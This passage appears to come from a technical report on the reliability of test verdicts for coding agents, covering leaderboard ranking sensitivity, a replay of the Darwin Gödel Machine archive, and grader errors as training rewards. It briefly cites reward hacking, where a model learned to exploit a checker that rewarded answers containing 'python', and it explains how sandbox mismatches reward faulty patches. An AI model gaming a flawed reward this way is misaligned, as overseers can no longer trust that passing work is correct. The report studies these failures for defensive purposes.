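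A few tasks can largely determine a ranking even when most of the individual results are clear. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent matches the reference patch. SWE-fficiency averages speed ratios in a way that gives very slow results so much weight that the worst ten of its 498 tasks made up 58.5 to 82.8 percent of a submission's score weight. Eight submissions appeared on both leaderboards, and 9 of the 28 possible pairs were ordered differently. The GPT-5 submission was seventh on one and second on the other. Part of the difference comes from the different tasks, but 6 pairs were still ordered differently when the researchers applied GSO's rule to both. It would be worth rerunning the few tasks that dominate SWE-fficiency's ranking before relying on it.

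### Replaying the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that modifies its own program and uses test verdicts to decide which versions to develop further. Its published archive holds 6,006 evaluations of 245 agent versions on SWE-bench Verified tasks. Ding and colleagues used this archive to find out whether unreliable verdicts could have changed the project's main conclusions about which version was best and how the full system ranked against two reduced variants.

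They replayed the saved patches from 1,929 evaluations, concentrating on the leading versions. Of the 23 archived verdicts that disagreed with all six reruns, 16 are the network and Django cases described earlier. The other seven followed a correction to one task's list of required tests, which changed the grading standard rather than the environment.

On the second host, Ding and colleagues also repeated the evaluations with rebuilt task images. The majority verdict of three runs changed in 16 of the 1,929 cases, or 0.83 percent. Eight of these were patches for the astronomy library Astropy that failed every run in the old images and passed every run in the new ones. The old and new images had different versions of the test program pytest, but nobody has confirmed that this caused these reversals.

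The best version and the ranking stayed the same in every comparison. The margins help to explain why.

| Recorded comparison | Results | Verdict changes needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Best version against runner-up | 100 of 200 against 87 of 200 | 13 |
| Full system against the variant without self-improvement | 100 of 200 against 23 of 59 | 7 |
| Variant without self-improvement against the variant without open-ended exploration | 23 of 59 against 14 of 60 | 10 |

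All of these changes would have to favour the same side. The 23 disagreements exceed the 7 needed for the middle comparison, but 22 of them fell on versions of the full system and none on the variant without self-improvement. The disagreements for the best version and the runner-up cancelled out exactly. The conclusions therefore held partly because the margins were wide and partly because of where the disagreements happened to fall.

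The agent makes decisions with much narrower margins while it is running. Its released code requires a version to solve four of its first ten tasks before testing it on more, so a single verdict can decide whether a whole line of development continues. Ding and colleagues could not replay these decisions because the archive does not match the released code. Of the 89 versions they examined, 38 had fewer successes than the rule requires.

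Regrading saved patches also leaves out the variation between agent runs. Bjarnason and colleagues' typical standard deviation of 1.5 points is for 500 tasks; for 200 tasks, it would be about 2.4 points for one run and 3.4 points for the difference between two. The best version's lead of 6.5 points is nearly twice that, so it would probably still lead if both versions attempted the tasks again. This estimate is rough because it uses the variation of other agents. Choosing the best of eight versions also tends to favour one that was lucky.

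A narrow lead needs much more evidence. Suppose one agent solves 104 of 200 tasks and another solves 100, with 14 tasks solved only by the first and 10 only by the second. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen more than half the time. Changing four verdicts could produce a tie. The first step is to check the 24 tasks on which the agents differ for flaky tests, missing packages and other faults. Then both agents need more runs, about 23 each to detect a 2-point gap on 200 tasks with the variation assumed above. The finished work should also be tested in a rebuilt image or under the target's settings.

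### When the verdict is a training reward

Training turns many verdicts into a change in the model, so one wrong verdict matters little but a consistent error can matter a great deal. In a common method, the model writes several solutions to the same task, and training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that the direction of learning depends on

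J = s − f

which is the pass rate of right solutions minus the pass rate of wrong ones. If J is positive, right solutions become more common. If it is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if it is negative, wrong solutions take over. Experiments with artificial errors in Python tasks showed the same turning point.

In the example at the start of this section, J is 0.75 if 20 percent of wrong changes pass and 0.35 if 60 percent pass. Both values are positive, so the model should learn something useful in either sandbox. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the lower value only slows learning.

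That conclusion holds best for random errors. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In one experiment they cite, a model trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" was correct 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.6 percent with an accurate checker.

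Differences between a sandbox and the target system produce consistent errors of this kind. On the billing task, the faulty patch and a correct one both pass in a UTC sandbox, so J is zero for that pair and training does not favour the correct one. If the correct patch needs a time-zone database that the task image lacks, it fails while the faulty patch passes. J is then −1, and training favours the faulty patch. An average of 0.75 over all tasks could hide both problems, so it makes sense to calculate J separately for each kind of task.

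The rates can also change during training, so measurements made beforehand may not hold at the end. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based grader that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers at first, but only 17 percent once a stronger model was writing them.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

A team can weigh the odds from Bayes' rule against the harm a mistake would do. If the odds that a passing change is right are 19 to 1, releasing every passing change is worthwhile as long as the harm from a wrong one is less than 19 times the benefit of a right one. At 6.3 to 1, the harm must be less than 6.3 times the benefit. A fault that the team can notice and revert within minutes may well meet this condition.

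Sandbox replays alone are almost never enough to justify letting an agent permanently delete customers' records. If a mistake would do a thousand times as much harm as a correct action does good, the operator needs to show that fewer than about one action in a thousand goes wrong. That takes 2,995 successful replays without a failure, all of actions that the difference between the sandbox and the real system could affect. Hardly any operator has that many, so for such actions they have to rely on limiting the damage and on checks built into the action itself, such as the conditional writes and small first stages described for live systems.

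| Decision | Least evidence needed | When that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking agents | The same tasks, limits and grader for all agents; enough runs of each to detect the gap that matters; a lead larger than the number of verdicts that could plausibly change | The lead depends on a few tasks, or it disappears in a rebuilt image or under another reasonable scoring rule |
| Training reward | Pass rates for known right and known wrong solutions, with right ones clearly ahead on every kind of task; regular replays of rewarded work under the target's conditions | The model finds a pattern that earns rewards without solving the task, or right solutions of one kind always fail |
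| Merging code | Repeated passes with the target's versions, settings and limits; at least some tests that the agent did not write; a limit on false passes from affected cases; a quick way to revert | A fault could stay unnoticed for weeks, or the change affects something that no replay has covered |
| Irreversible action | A rehearsal on a current copy; a check of the live state that is part of the action; a small first stage with independent reading back; approval from a person who knows what cannot be undone | The action has no small first stage, or nobody can confirm the live state when it runs |
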